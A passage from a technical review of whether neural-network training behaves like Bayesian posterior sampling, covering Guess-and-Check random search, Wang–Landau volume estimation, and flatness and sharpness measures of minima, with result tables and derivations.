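| 512 | standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times standard | 2.14% |

These effects are small compared with 30 orders of magnitude, but they can more than double the error rate. Raising the learning rate offset much of the harm from large batches, as the noise-scale theory of SGD predicts. But larger batches improved generalization with squared error, so the noise scale alone can't explain the results.

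The choice of optimizer mattered less. Adam and Adagrad reached functions with very similar frequencies, and so did RMSprop and Adadelta, with a noticeable difference between the two pairs. (All four adapt the step size for each weight.)

Stopping training as soon as the network fits all the data might also distort the comparison, since it leaves the weights at the edge of the region that fits the data, while a posterior sampler draws from the whole region. Mingard and colleagues tested this by training with Adagrad for another 64 passes through the data, and agreement with the posterior stayed about the same. In high dimensions, most of a region's volume is near its edge anyway.

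### When the agreement breaks down

The theory gives little reason to expect such agreement, since SGD would need unrealistically long runs to sample the posterior even if its noise were ideal. Mingard and colleagues offer a rough explanation that doesn't require SGD to reach a stationary state. If the volumes of functions differ by many orders of magnitude, training probably reaches the larger-volume functions from more starting weights, and the details of the optimizer are too minor to reverse that order. They compare this to evolution, where random mutation tends to find the RNA shapes that the most gene sequences produce, because it comes across them first.

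If this is right, the agreement should weaken when differences in volume are smaller. Mingard and colleagues tested this by giving 20% of the training digits random labels. The average error was then 5.8% for the posterior and 13.4% for the optimizer. Functions that appeared in both the posterior sample and the training runs still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior, but only 24.3% of the runs.

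Their explanation, that a weaker bias leaves more room for other influences, is plausible. Still, the result seriously limits what we can conclude from the main experiment about flawed training signals. Wrong labels are the simplest kind of flaw, and with 20% of labels wrong, the posterior was already a poor predictor of which function training would reach.

### The limits of the Gaussian-process estimate

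The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues had checked it against a network with two hidden layers of 784 units by drawing ten million random settings of the weights and recording the labels the network gave to ten images of digits. The frequencies of the labelings matched those of the Gaussian process very closely. But ten images have only 1,024 possible labelings, and the check involved no training data, so it provides little evidence about how good the approximation is after conditioning on 10,000 labels, where small errors in the prior could add up. Networks of finite width also adjust their internal features to the data, which does not happen in the infinitely wide limit.

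The estimates for cross-entropy have another source of error. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that expectation propagation seemed to overestimate probabilities. Mingard and colleagues' estimates summed to about 0.1 over all the functions, instead of 1. An error of that size hardly matters for a trend that covers dozens of orders of magnitude, but it makes the finer comparisons unreliable. The experiments with squared error avoid this problem and generally show the closer match.

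The small test sets are harder to fix. Doubling the number of test inputs roughly squares the number of training runs needed, so a test set of 200 images would take about 10^12 runs instead of the million needed for 100. Mingard and colleagues suggest multiplying probabilities from smaller sets, but that assumes the results on those sets are independent, which a larger experiment would need to test.

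For AI safety, the main gap concerns rare functions. A million training runs will probably miss any function that training reaches less than once in a million runs. If a function has a posterior probability of 10^−12 but SGD reaches it with probability 10^−7, training favors it by a factor of 100,000, or 11.5 nats, and the experiment would probably not detect this bias. Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that *P*SGD continues to follow *P*B for functions with many errors.

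In these experiments, two networks count as the same function if they agree on 100 ordinary images, even if they behave completely differently on unusual inputs.

The experiments counted how often training and random sampling reached each function, but did not measure the distribution of the weights. A comment on the forum post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* summarizes the results as showing that training samples weight settings roughly in proportion to their density in the prior. This is a stronger claim about sampling, and it cannot be tested by counting how often each function appears.

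### Sampling the posterior directly

Another check is to sample a finite network's weights from their posterior, without using a Gaussian process. Wenzel and colleagues did this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences from SGD than the infinite-width approximation suggests. Posterior samples predicted worse than ordinary training unless the temperature was lowered below 1, which concentrates the samples where the posterior density is highest. Researchers call this the cold-posterior effect. If this effect were a general property of neural networks, it would suggest that SGD does something better than posterior sampling.

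Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used a more accurate sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* This method gives the weights a random velocity and simulates their frictionless motion over the loss surface in many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that keeps the posterior as the stationary distribution. Izmailov and colleagues found little evidence of a cold-posterior effect and attributed most of the effect reported earlier to data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of the images.

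They also compared the posterior with deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. An ensemble is effectively a small sample from the distribution that training produces. Its predictions differed measurably from the posterior's and were somewhat less accurate on ordinary test data. But the posterior generalized surprisingly badly to inputs that differed from the training data, such as images with added noise. This suggests that agreement on familiar inputs may not extend to unfamiliar ones. It doesn't contradict the digit experiments, which used a much coarser measure and only familiar inputs.

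### Changing the prior

All of these comparisons are correlational. A stronger test would change the prior and see whether the trained networks change with it. This is difficult with the common ReLU units, which output zero when their summed input is negative and the sum itself otherwise, because ReLU networks favor simple functions at almost any weight scale. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used tanh units, which squash their output to between −1 and 1. A deep tanh network with large enough initial weights becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

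In one experiment, researchers built a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs and varied the standard deviation of its initial weights from 1 to 8. The network's prior resembled that of a ReLU network at 1 and favored simple functions less strongly at 8. They then trained each version on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested it on the rest, using 1,000 random starts for each target function.

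On simple targets, the chaotic network generalized significantly worse. It usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the function the ordinary network learned most often was simpler than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets, as expected if a preference for simplicity helps only when the true rule is simple. Mingard, Rees and colleagues also trained on 100 inputs and compared 10,000 solutions from each network. A complexity of about 70 separated the two sets, with all of the chaotic network's solutions at or above it and all of the ordinary network's at or below it.

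Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimate that the chaotic prior still makes the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But complex functions together take up most of the volume, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*, while the probability of each function falls more slowly than that. In the ordinary network, the probability falls at about the same rate as the number grows, so every level of complexity gets a similar share of the total volume. A simple function can therefore be an unlikely result of training even when it has far more volume than any single complex one.

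The experiment does not completely separate the prior from the optimizer, because each run starts from weights drawn at the new scale, and larger initial weights also change how training proceeds. But Mingard, Rees and colleagues calculated a posterior from the prior and an approximate likelihood, without modeling SGD, and it accurately predicted what the trained networks learned. If the larger weights had worsened generalization mainly by disrupting training, that prediction should have failed.

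## Networks found by random search compared with trained networks

When there are only a few dozen training examples, researchers can run Guess and Check instead of relying on the infinite-width approximation. They can then compare the networks it finds with trained networks of the same finite size.

### Guess and Check on a few images

Chiang and colleagues trained networks with several optimizers that use no gradients, including Guess and Check. Another, Pattern Search, tries changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. With small training sets, both reached test accuracies comparable to SGD's, and the researchers concluded that generalization does not depend strongly on the optimizer.

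The number of networks that random search must try rises steeply with the number of images and classes. A function that labels images at random has a one in 65,536 chance of labeling 16 images from two classes correctly, and a one in 4.3 billion chance with 32 images. With 32 images and ten classes, the chance is one in 10^32.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement with SGD to a poor choice of initial weights. They trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 images. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales the weights to each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about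 the same.

The scale of the weights matters for SGD but not for Guess and Check. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights in one layer by ten multiplies the outputs by ten and leaves every predicted label unchanged. Guess and Check depends only on these labels, while SGD depends on the loss, which is 0.31 for an image if the correct output exceeds the other by 1, but only 0.00005 if it exceeds it by 10. The gradient shrinks along with the loss. Weights between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so SGD practically stopped once it had fit the images.

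Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fit all 16 training images and were exact samples from the posterior with an all-or-nothing likelihood. Any procedure that samples this posterior would have left their average test accuracy unchanged, but SGD improved almost all of them, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from ordinary random starts. So on this task the density term in Scherlis and Belrose's identity was large, and training ended in a part of the fitting region that random sampling seldom reaches.

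The all-or-nothing likelihood may exaggerate the difference. SGD minimizes a graded loss, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, and a posterior based on that loss would also give more weight to confident networks. But a correctly classified image has a loss below ln 2, so the total loss on 16 of them is at most 11.1 nats. The graded posterior can therefore favor one fitting network over another by a factor of at most 65,536. Peleg and Hein did not measure whether the more confident networks occupy less volume by more than this factor.

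### Wider and deeper networks

A network's margin on an image is the distance in input space from that image to the nearest point the network would label differently. Peleg and Hein think SGD generalizes better because it finds networks with larger margins. The loss alone doesn't reliably indicate the margin, because scaling up the weights lowers the loss without moving the boundary between the classes. A fair comparison has to divide out the scale of the weights, and the choice of method greatly affected the results.

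Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the norms of the weight matrices. At the same normalized loss, wider networks found by Guess and Check generalized better than narrower ones, which suggested that width increases the volume of good solutions. Peleg and Hein object that this norm depends on the rank of the matrices, so normalized losses aren't comparable across widths. They divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input, and the result reversed, with wider random networks generalizing worse at the same normalized loss.

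Because of this ambiguity, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy. They tested a fully connected network, LeNet and a small ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) on pairs of classes, such as the digits 0 and 7 or birds and ships. Extra width clearly improved the test accuracy of networks trained with SGD in every case. It made almost no difference to the accuracy of networks found by Guess and Check, or to the probability that a random network fits the training data. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD.

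The narrow networks could represent a solution that generalizes well, but SGD did not find one with only a few training images. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it still fit them all and generalized much better.

Adding layers, by contrast, made the networks that Peleg and Hein found by Guess and Check generalize worse, while networks trained with SGD either got worse as well or stayed the same. They attribute this to the architecture, since it affected both methods. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and suspect that with enough data it would help Guess and Check too, but the search would take far too long to test this.

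### The Wang–Landau method

Guess and Check spends nearly all its time on networks that don't fit. Counting every network would also take too long. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Density of states in neural networks* that a unit with 100 weights, each either −1 or 1, has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings. Visiting them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years. The Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, can estimate the volume of a rare region without waiting for random draws to land there.

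The aim is to find *g*(*A*, *Q*), the number of weight settings with training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*. With continuous weights, *g* is a volume, and physicists call its logarithm the entropy. For example, suppose the true rule for the toy unit with 27 settings is "copy *x*2". Of the 15 settings that fit the two training examples, 12 get neither of the unseen inputs right, two get one right, and one gets both right. At full training accuracy, *g* is 12, 2 and 1 for test accuracies of 0%, 50% and 100%.

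In a larger network *g* is unknown, and the algorithm estimates it during a random walk through the weights:

1. Set the estimate of *g* to 1 for every combination of accuracies, and start a visit counter for each combination at zero.
2. Propose a small random change to the weights, and calculate the new accuracies *A*′ and *Q*′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, *g*(*A*, *Q*)/*g*(*A*′, *Q*′)). Otherwise keep the old weights.
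4. Multiply the estimate of *g* for the current combination by a factor *f*, which starts at *e* (about 2.718), and add one to its counter.
5. Once all the counters are roughly equal, replace *f* with its square root and reset the counters. Repeat from step 2 until *f* is extremely close to 1.

If the estimate for some combination is too low, the walk visits that combination too often, and each visit raises the estimate. When the estimates are correct, the walk spends equal time on every combination. In the toy unit, it would always accept a proposed change from "always 0" to "copy *x*2", but would accept the reverse change only one time in 12. The single setting for "copy *x*2" then gets as many visits as all 12 settings for "always 0" together, so the walk finds it easily. The result gives ratios between volumes, which are enough for the volume hypothesis.

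Mele and colleagues applied the method only to training error. To test the volume hypothesis, researchers must also record test accuracy, as in the list above.

### Typical networks that generalize better than trained ones

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, studied small networks that separate two interlocking spirals of 20 points each. At each level of training loss, Zhang calculated the average test accuracy of all networks with that loss, weighted by volume in parameter space, and compared it with the accuracy of networks trained using Adam. The trained networks scored between 71% and 78%, and the averages were between 83% and 87%. The average was 9 to 12 percentage points higher in all eight comparisons.

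Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the comparison to larger networks and real data, using a version of the algorithm that simulates molecular motion and updates all the weights at once. The table compares typical networks with networks trained by SGD at the same low training loss.

| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical network compared with SGD |
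|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals (smallest network) | 40 | 116 | Much better |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | Better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| Small color photographs | 2,500 | 43,604 | Much better |
| Polymer properties | about 449 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

In the polymer task, a language model turns a written chemical formula into numbers, and a small network predicts a property from those numbers. Yang and colleagues present the task as language modeling because of the first step, but they froze the language model and sampled only the small network.

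At high training loss, typical networks did no better than random guessing, as expected if the sampling works. As the loss fell, their test accuracy rose steeply before leveling off. On the digits, it kept rising until the loss was around 0.02. This dependence on loss may explain part of the conflict with Peleg and Hein. Guess and Check accepts any network that gets the labels right, however small the margin, while Yang and colleagues looked at typical networks with very low losses. If the weights can't grow without limit (Zhang restricted them to a fixed range), a very low loss requires larger margins, and networks with larger margins seem to generalize better whether or not SGD produced them.

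The advantage also depended on width. On a regression version of the spiral task with 250 training points, Yang and colleagues varied the width of two hidden layers from 30 to 1,000. The typical network's lead over networks trained with Adam shrank as the width grew, and it disappeared at 1,000, where the network had more than a million weights. The other tasks showed a similar trend. The lead was therefore largest in the networks least representative of modern ones, which are much wider than 30 units.

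Typical and trained networks can also differ when their test accuracy is the same. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that learned modular arithmetic, some sampled with this method and some trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. After memorizing additional noisy data, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%.

### The size of the training set

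Pakman and colleagues proposed that the disagreement comes from the amount of training data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, and Yang and colleagues generally used more. To test this, Pakman and colleagues used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes, taken from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

They restricted every weight to −1 or 1 to make the counting manageable. They split the range of accuracies among several random walks and let neighboring walks swap networks. Each step flipped three to nine weights and re-evaluated the network on all the training and test images. On the two larger training sets, the walks took 274 to 645 hours to converge.

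A network picked at random from those that fit all the training images would almost certainly have a test accuracy near one peak value, because the number of such networks fell off quickly on both sides of it. Pakman and colleagues compared this peak with the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent, using either the full training set or a small batch at each step. Both versions used Adam and kept an adjustable real number behind each binary weight. These are the results for their base network on MNIST.

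| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | Lead over random | SGD | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

Pakman and colleagues repeated this on both datasets with a deeper and a wider network. From 30 to 300 images, the lead of gradient-based training fell in all 12 comparisons. From 300 to 600, it fell in eight and rose in four. The rises were in the deeper network on MNIST with both training methods, and in the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST with SGD. They are weak evidence against the trend because they were between 0.6 and 4.3 points, and accuracy varied by more than that between training runs.

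Full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise, beat SGD in 16 of 18 cases. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling therefore does not come from the batch noise that theories of SGD as a Bayesian sampler depend on.

Gradient descent's lead also shrinks partly because both methods improve, which leaves less room for a gap between them. On MNIST, the base network's error under random sampling was 1.7 times its error under full-batch gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times at 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, in line with Pakman and colleagues' account. Together, the two datasets don't establish that the advantage would vanish with more data, and at 600 images full-batch gradient descent still led by between 5.4 and 13.5 points.

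The amount of data does not fully explain the conflict either. Yang and colleagues found that typical networks did better than SGD-trained networks on 250 digit images, and Zhang found that they did better than Adam-trained networks on 40 spiral points. Pakman and colleagues found the reverse with 300 images. The number of weights per training example fits these results at least as well. Yang and colleagues' digit network had about 1.4 weights per image, while Pakman and colleagues' base network had about 250 with 300 images and 130 with 600. The advantage of typical networks was also weak on the polymer task, which had 86 weights per example, and it disappeared in the widest spiral network, which had about 4,000.

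Pakman and colleagues' results for a wider network, which had twice as many weights as the base network, only partly support this explanation. SGD's lead was larger in the wider network in five of six comparisons, but full-batch gradient descent's lead was larger in only three.

The networks that Pakman and colleagues used had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, and restricting those weights to −1 and 1 makes the networks quite different from ordinary ones. The researchers also searched only a ten-point range of test accuracies around a peak they had located by trial and error. They say they aimed to isolate a geometric effect, not to model large-scale training.

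### Why a random search can generalize

Guess and Check would be a strange way to learn if it needed as many examples as guesses. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that it needs far fewer. Suppose random weights compute the true function with probability *p*. The true function fits any correctly labeled training set, so the search ends at the latest when it draws that function, which takes 1/*p* guesses on average. In the toy unit, "copy *x*2" has *p* = 1/27, and the search takes at most 27 guesses on average. (With only two training examples it takes 1.8, because most settings fit.)

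So the search in effect chooses from a list of about 1/*p* functions, drawn without using the training data. A function with an error rate above *ε* gets all *N* random examples right with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^*N*, which is less than e^(−*εN*). The probability that the list contains such a function that fits all *N* examples is therefore at most about e^(−*εN*)/*p*, which is small once *N* is well above ln(1/*p*)/*ε*.

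The full proof also has to deal with the fact that the length of the list depends on the data. For *p* below 1/2 and *δ* below 1/5, Buzaglo and colleagues show that the error is below *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ* if

$$N>\frac{\ln\frac1p+3\ln\frac2\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

If the probability *p* of drawing the true function is 10^−100, for instance, finding it would take about 10^100 guesses, but about 4,800 examples are enough for an error below 5% with 95% confidence. Pakman and colleagues note that Berchenko made the same connection in 2024 for a "naive algorithm" equivalent to Guess and Check.

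The argument also gives a version of the majority claim. With the same *p* and 10,000 examples, networks with an error above 5% almost certainly make up less than one part in 10^19 of the volume of fitting networks. With only 16 or 30 examples, the theorem guarantees nothing unless *p* is fairly large, so the poor results of random search on tiny training sets are consistent with it.

To apply the theorem, one needs to know that *p* is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow network, the teacher, computes the true function, and that each weight takes one of *Q* possible values, including zero. A wider network of the same depth can copy the teacher by giving some of its units the teacher's weights and setting the connections from all other units into those to zero. The weights leading into the other units can then have any value. Only the constrained weights reduce *p*,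 so

$$\ln\frac1p\le\ln Q\,\sum_{l}d_l^{*}\,(d_{l-1}+1)$$

where *d*l is the width of layer *l* in the large network and *d**l its width in the teacher.

Suppose the large network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output, and the teacher's hidden layers have ten units each. The large network has about 1.8 million weights, but copying the teacher constrains only 18,861 of them. With 256 possible values per weight, ln(1/*p*) is at most about 105,000, and the theorem guarantees an error below 5% with about 2.1 million examples. A classical bound that counts all the weights would require around 200 million. Both figures far exceed the 60,000 images in the full MNIST training set, so the theorem explains how random search can generalize at all, but not why networks do so well with ordinary amounts of data.

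With continuous weights, an exact copy of the teacher has zero volume. Madhow and Wang therefore let each copied weight vary within a small interval, which works if the teacher's output is stable under small changes to its weights. They also switch off the surplus units by giving them strongly negative biases, so that their ReLU outputs are zero and their outgoing weights have no effect.

Their method can also handle wrong labels. Suppose an adversary looks at the inputs and changes the labels of *m* out of *n* examples. Madhow and Wang extend the small network with a part that memorizes the changed examples and has almost no effect elsewhere. Many large networks can copy this combination, and the error of a random fitting network, measured against the true rule, is at most of the order of

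$$\frac{W\,(wD+m)\,d}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. *W* and *D* are the width and depth of the large network, and *w* and *d* are those of the small one.

The adversary can choose which labels to change, so the theorem covers systematic flaws in the training signal as well as random mistakes. But the guarantee is weak. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the error bound never falls below roughly that share multiplied by the width *W*. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 100, the bound is about 1, which guarantees nothing. Typical networks may do much better, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

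### Where random search provably fails

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. In a standard version of the problem, the learner is given some entries of a matrix and must fill in the rest. The model is a product of several matrices, which correspond to layers. The inner dimensions of the product are the network's width, and the number of matrices is its depth.

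The missing entries are predictable only if the matrix has some structure, usually low rank. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row of a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one is 2, 4 and the second row starts with 3, the last entry must be 6.

Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check generalizes worse as width increases, and that gradient descent does better. To their knowledge, this is the first proof in a standard setting that random search is inferior to gradient descent. The volume hypothesis therefore fails in this model when the network is wide enough relative to its depth.

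The linear case shows why width harms random search. Each entry in a product of two random matrices is a sum with one term for every hidden unit. With suitable scaling, the entries become independent Gaussian numbers as the width grows. The known entries then carry no information about the missing ones, so in nearly all the volume that fits the data, the missing entries are arbitrary. Gradient descent can still find the low-rank answer because it tends toward low-rank solutions from a suitable starting point.

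This doesn't contradict Buzaglo and colleagues. Their bound on ln(1/*p*) increases with the width of the large network, so for a fixed number of examples, their guarantee disappears as that network gets wider.

Random search may still work in some very wide networks. The infinitely wide networks that Mingard and colleagues used to approximate the posterior generalized well on digits. Those networks tend to give similar images similar outputs, so a training image provides information about new ones. Two different entries of a matrix have no such similarity, so under a wide network's prior, one entry doesn't provide information about the other in this way.

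Alexander and colleagues prove that depth has the opposite effect, with Guess and Check generalizing better as the number of factors grows. A product of many random matrices of fixed width tends to stretch one direction far more than all others, which brings it close to rank one. Greater depth therefore gives more of the volume to matrices whose structure makes the missing entries predictable.

Experiments on ordinary networks don't show a consistent effect of either width or depth on the test accuracy of typical networks that fit the training data. The table gives the results.

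| Source | More width | More depth |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, images | Little change | Worse |
| Zhang, spirals | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues, images | Better in five of six cases | Better in three of six cases |
| Alexander and colleagues, matrices | Worse | Better |

The findings probably conflict because changing the architecture changes which functions have a large volume. Depth favors low-rank matrices, so it helps when the target has low rank. Peleg and Hein found that deeper random networks were less likely to fit their images, which suggests that the extra layers shifted volume away from functions that fit those images.

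## Flatness, sharpness and the measurement of volume

Pakman and colleagues needed hundreds of hours to measure volumes in networks with about 100,000 weights. For larger networks, researchers usually examine the region of parameter space around a single trained network. They have traditionally measured its flatness, assuming that flat minima have large volumes and that minima with large volumes generalize well. Neither assumption always holds, and newer methods try to estimate the volume directly.

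### Why flat minima should generalize

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with similarly small error. They developed the idea further in *Flat Minima* (1997). To measure such a region, they centered a box on a setting of the weights and made it as large as possible without raising the error above a tolerable level. If weight *i* can move by Δi in either direction, the volume of the box is the product of all the 2Δi, and

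$$B=-\sum_i\log_2\Delta_i$$

is roughly the number of bits it takes to write the weights down. A weight that has to be right to within 1/1,024 costs ten bits, and one that has to be right to within 1/2 costs one. A larger box therefore means a shorter description.

A short description is desirable under the minimum description length principle, by which the best model minimizes the total length of the descriptions of the model and its errors. Hinton and van Camp had already applied this principle to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). The principle helps only if the true rule has a short description.

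Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added *B* to the training error and minimized the sum. They compared this method with ordinary training ten times, on a task with noisy labels and 200 training points. Networks trained the ordinary way had a test error 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above the lowest possible, while networks trained with their method were at most 0.25 points above it.

Huang and colleagues give a more geometric reason. Small changes to the weights shift the boundary between classes. If these shifts don't change how the training examples are classified, the boundary must be some distance from all of them, so new examples close to the old ones will probably be classified correctly too. They also built a task where the simple solution, a circular boundary between two rings of points, is sharp because the rings are so close together that the circle would almost touch both. SGD found irregular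 boundaries rather than the circle. These picked out individual points of one class and stayed away from the more numerous points of the other.

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) revived interest in flatness by connecting it to batch size. They trained each of six networks both with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the training set. They measured sharpness as the largest increase in loss within a small box around the solution, as a percentage of one plus the solution's loss. The table shows results for four of the networks.

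| Task | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Keskar and colleagues concluded that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima, while large batches leave them there. Large batches gave sharper and less accurate networks in all six cases. However, how much sharpness rose was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. On handwritten digits, sharpness rose about 170-fold, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

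Large batches also mean fewer updates per pass through the data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) replied to Keskar and colleagues that the small number of updates causes the accuracy gap, and that adjusting this number can remove the gap completely. If so, the sharp minima accompany the worse accuracy but may not cause it.

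### The volume of a quadratic bowl

Near a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, the loss rises by about ½Σλi*x*i², where *x*i is the distance along the *i*th main direction of the Hessian and λi is its eigenvalue. The points where the rise stays below *ε* form an ellipsoid. Its half-width along direction *i* is √(2*ε*/λi), so its volume is

$$V=\omega_n\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_i}}=\frac{\omega_n(2\varepsilon)^{n/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n}}$$

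where *ω*n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *n* dimensions. For a fixed *ε*, the volume is therefore proportional to the product of the inverse square roots of the eigenvalues.

Most measures of sharpness use a quantity other than volume, such as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian or the sum of all its eigenvalues (the trace). For example, a bowl with curvatures of 100 and 0.01 has the same area as one with curvatures of 1 and 1, but its largest eigenvalue is 100 times as big. In the networks Keskar and colleagues trained, the loss around sharp minima rose steeply only in a small subspace, with about 5% of the dimensions. The curvature in the steepest direction gives little information about the other 95%, which have more influence on the volume.

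The formula also fails on real networks. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) reports that most eigenvalues are near zero after training and some are still negative. A single zero eigenvalue makes the calculated volume infinite. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) avoids this problem by multiplying only the largest eigenvalues and treating the result as an inverse volume. But this ignores the nearly flat directions, which might account for most of the difference in volume between two networks.

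### One function, sharp and flat

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection, that the same function can have both sharp and flat minima. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. If the only training example is 1→1, the loss is *L* = ½(*ab* − 1)², and every point with *ab* = 1 computes the same function. The Hessian is

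$$H=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&2ab-1\\2ab-1&a^2\end{pmatrix}$$

At (1, 1), all four entries are 1, and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. At (10, 0.1), the diagonal entries are 0.01 and 100, and the eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0. The second point is 50 times as sharp by this measure, although the two networks give the same output for every input.

The same thing happens in ReLU networks, because multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Dinh and colleagues prove that this rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large at almost any minimum. So for every network that generalizes well, an arbitrarily sharp one generalizes equally well.

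Area is more robust in the small example. The map (*a*, *b*) → (*ca*, *b*/*c*) stretches the plane by *c* in one direction and shrinks it by *c* in the other, so with *c* = 10 it turns a patch of low-loss weights around (1, 1) into a patch of equal area around (10, 0.1). But infinitely many such patches fit along the curve *ab* = 1 without overlapping, so the whole low-loss region has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues prove that the low-loss region around every nonzero minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer also has infinite volume, so total volume cannot be used to compare these minima.

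A Gaussian prior makes the total volume finite, but the map does not preserve prior volume. With standard Gaussian weights, the density is proportional to e^−1 at (1, 1) and to about e^−50 at (10, 0.1), so a small patch around the second point has about 2 × 10^21 times less prior volume than a patch of equal area around the first. About 2.7% of random draws of *a* and *b* from this prior have a product between 0.9 and 1.1, and therefore a loss below 0.005. This total is the same wherever on the curve training ends. The objection therefore affects attempts to infer a *function's* prior volume from the surroundings of one point, but not the prior volume itself, which Mingard and colleagues compared with the results of training.

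*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports experiments that support this distinction. The log of a function's prior volume correlated well with test error even when rescaling the weights had destroyed the correlation between flatness and test error. With further training, the flatness of the rescaled networks quickly returned to a more typical value. So rescaled networks are unusual, and flatness may still be informative about networks straight from ordinary training.

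Rescaling two layers changes even the local volume when the layers have different numbers of weights. Multiplying a layer with *n*1 weights by *α* and dividing the next, with *n*2 weights, by *α* multiplies volumes by *α*^(*n*1 − *n*2). If the first layer has 784,000 weights and the second has 10,000, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's makes the patch around the network about 10^233,000 times as large without changing the network's behavior.

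Dinh and colleagues also point out that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, and that describing the same networks with different parameters can make sharp minima flat and flat ones sharp. Prior volume doesn't depend on this choice as long as one transforms the prior along with the coordinates. If someone instead draws the new parameters from a Gaussian, the prior is different, and the volume hypothesis predicts that training will favor different functions.

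### Measures that rescaling does not change

One remedy is to move each weight in proportion to its size. In the small example, changing *a* by a fraction *s* and *b* by a fraction *t* gives a loss of ½(*s* + *t* + *st*)² at every point with *ab* = 1, so all these points are equally sharp by this measure. Adaptive sharpness is based on this idea. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that adaptive sharpness is also unaffected by the usual rescalings in modern image networks and, approximately, in transformers. Huang and colleagues use a related method, filter normalization, which adjusts for the size of each group of weights that acts as a unit.

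Like the cross-entropy loss, adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the network's outputs. Dividing the outputs by their standard deviation removes this dependence.

These corrections make sharpness less useful for testing the volume hypothesis. A box with sides proportional to the weights is larger around large weights, but a Gaussian initialization is less likely to produce large weights. Adaptive sharpness avoids the objection by ignoring a network's location in parameter space, so it no longer indicates how often random initialization would land nearby.

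### Tests on many networks

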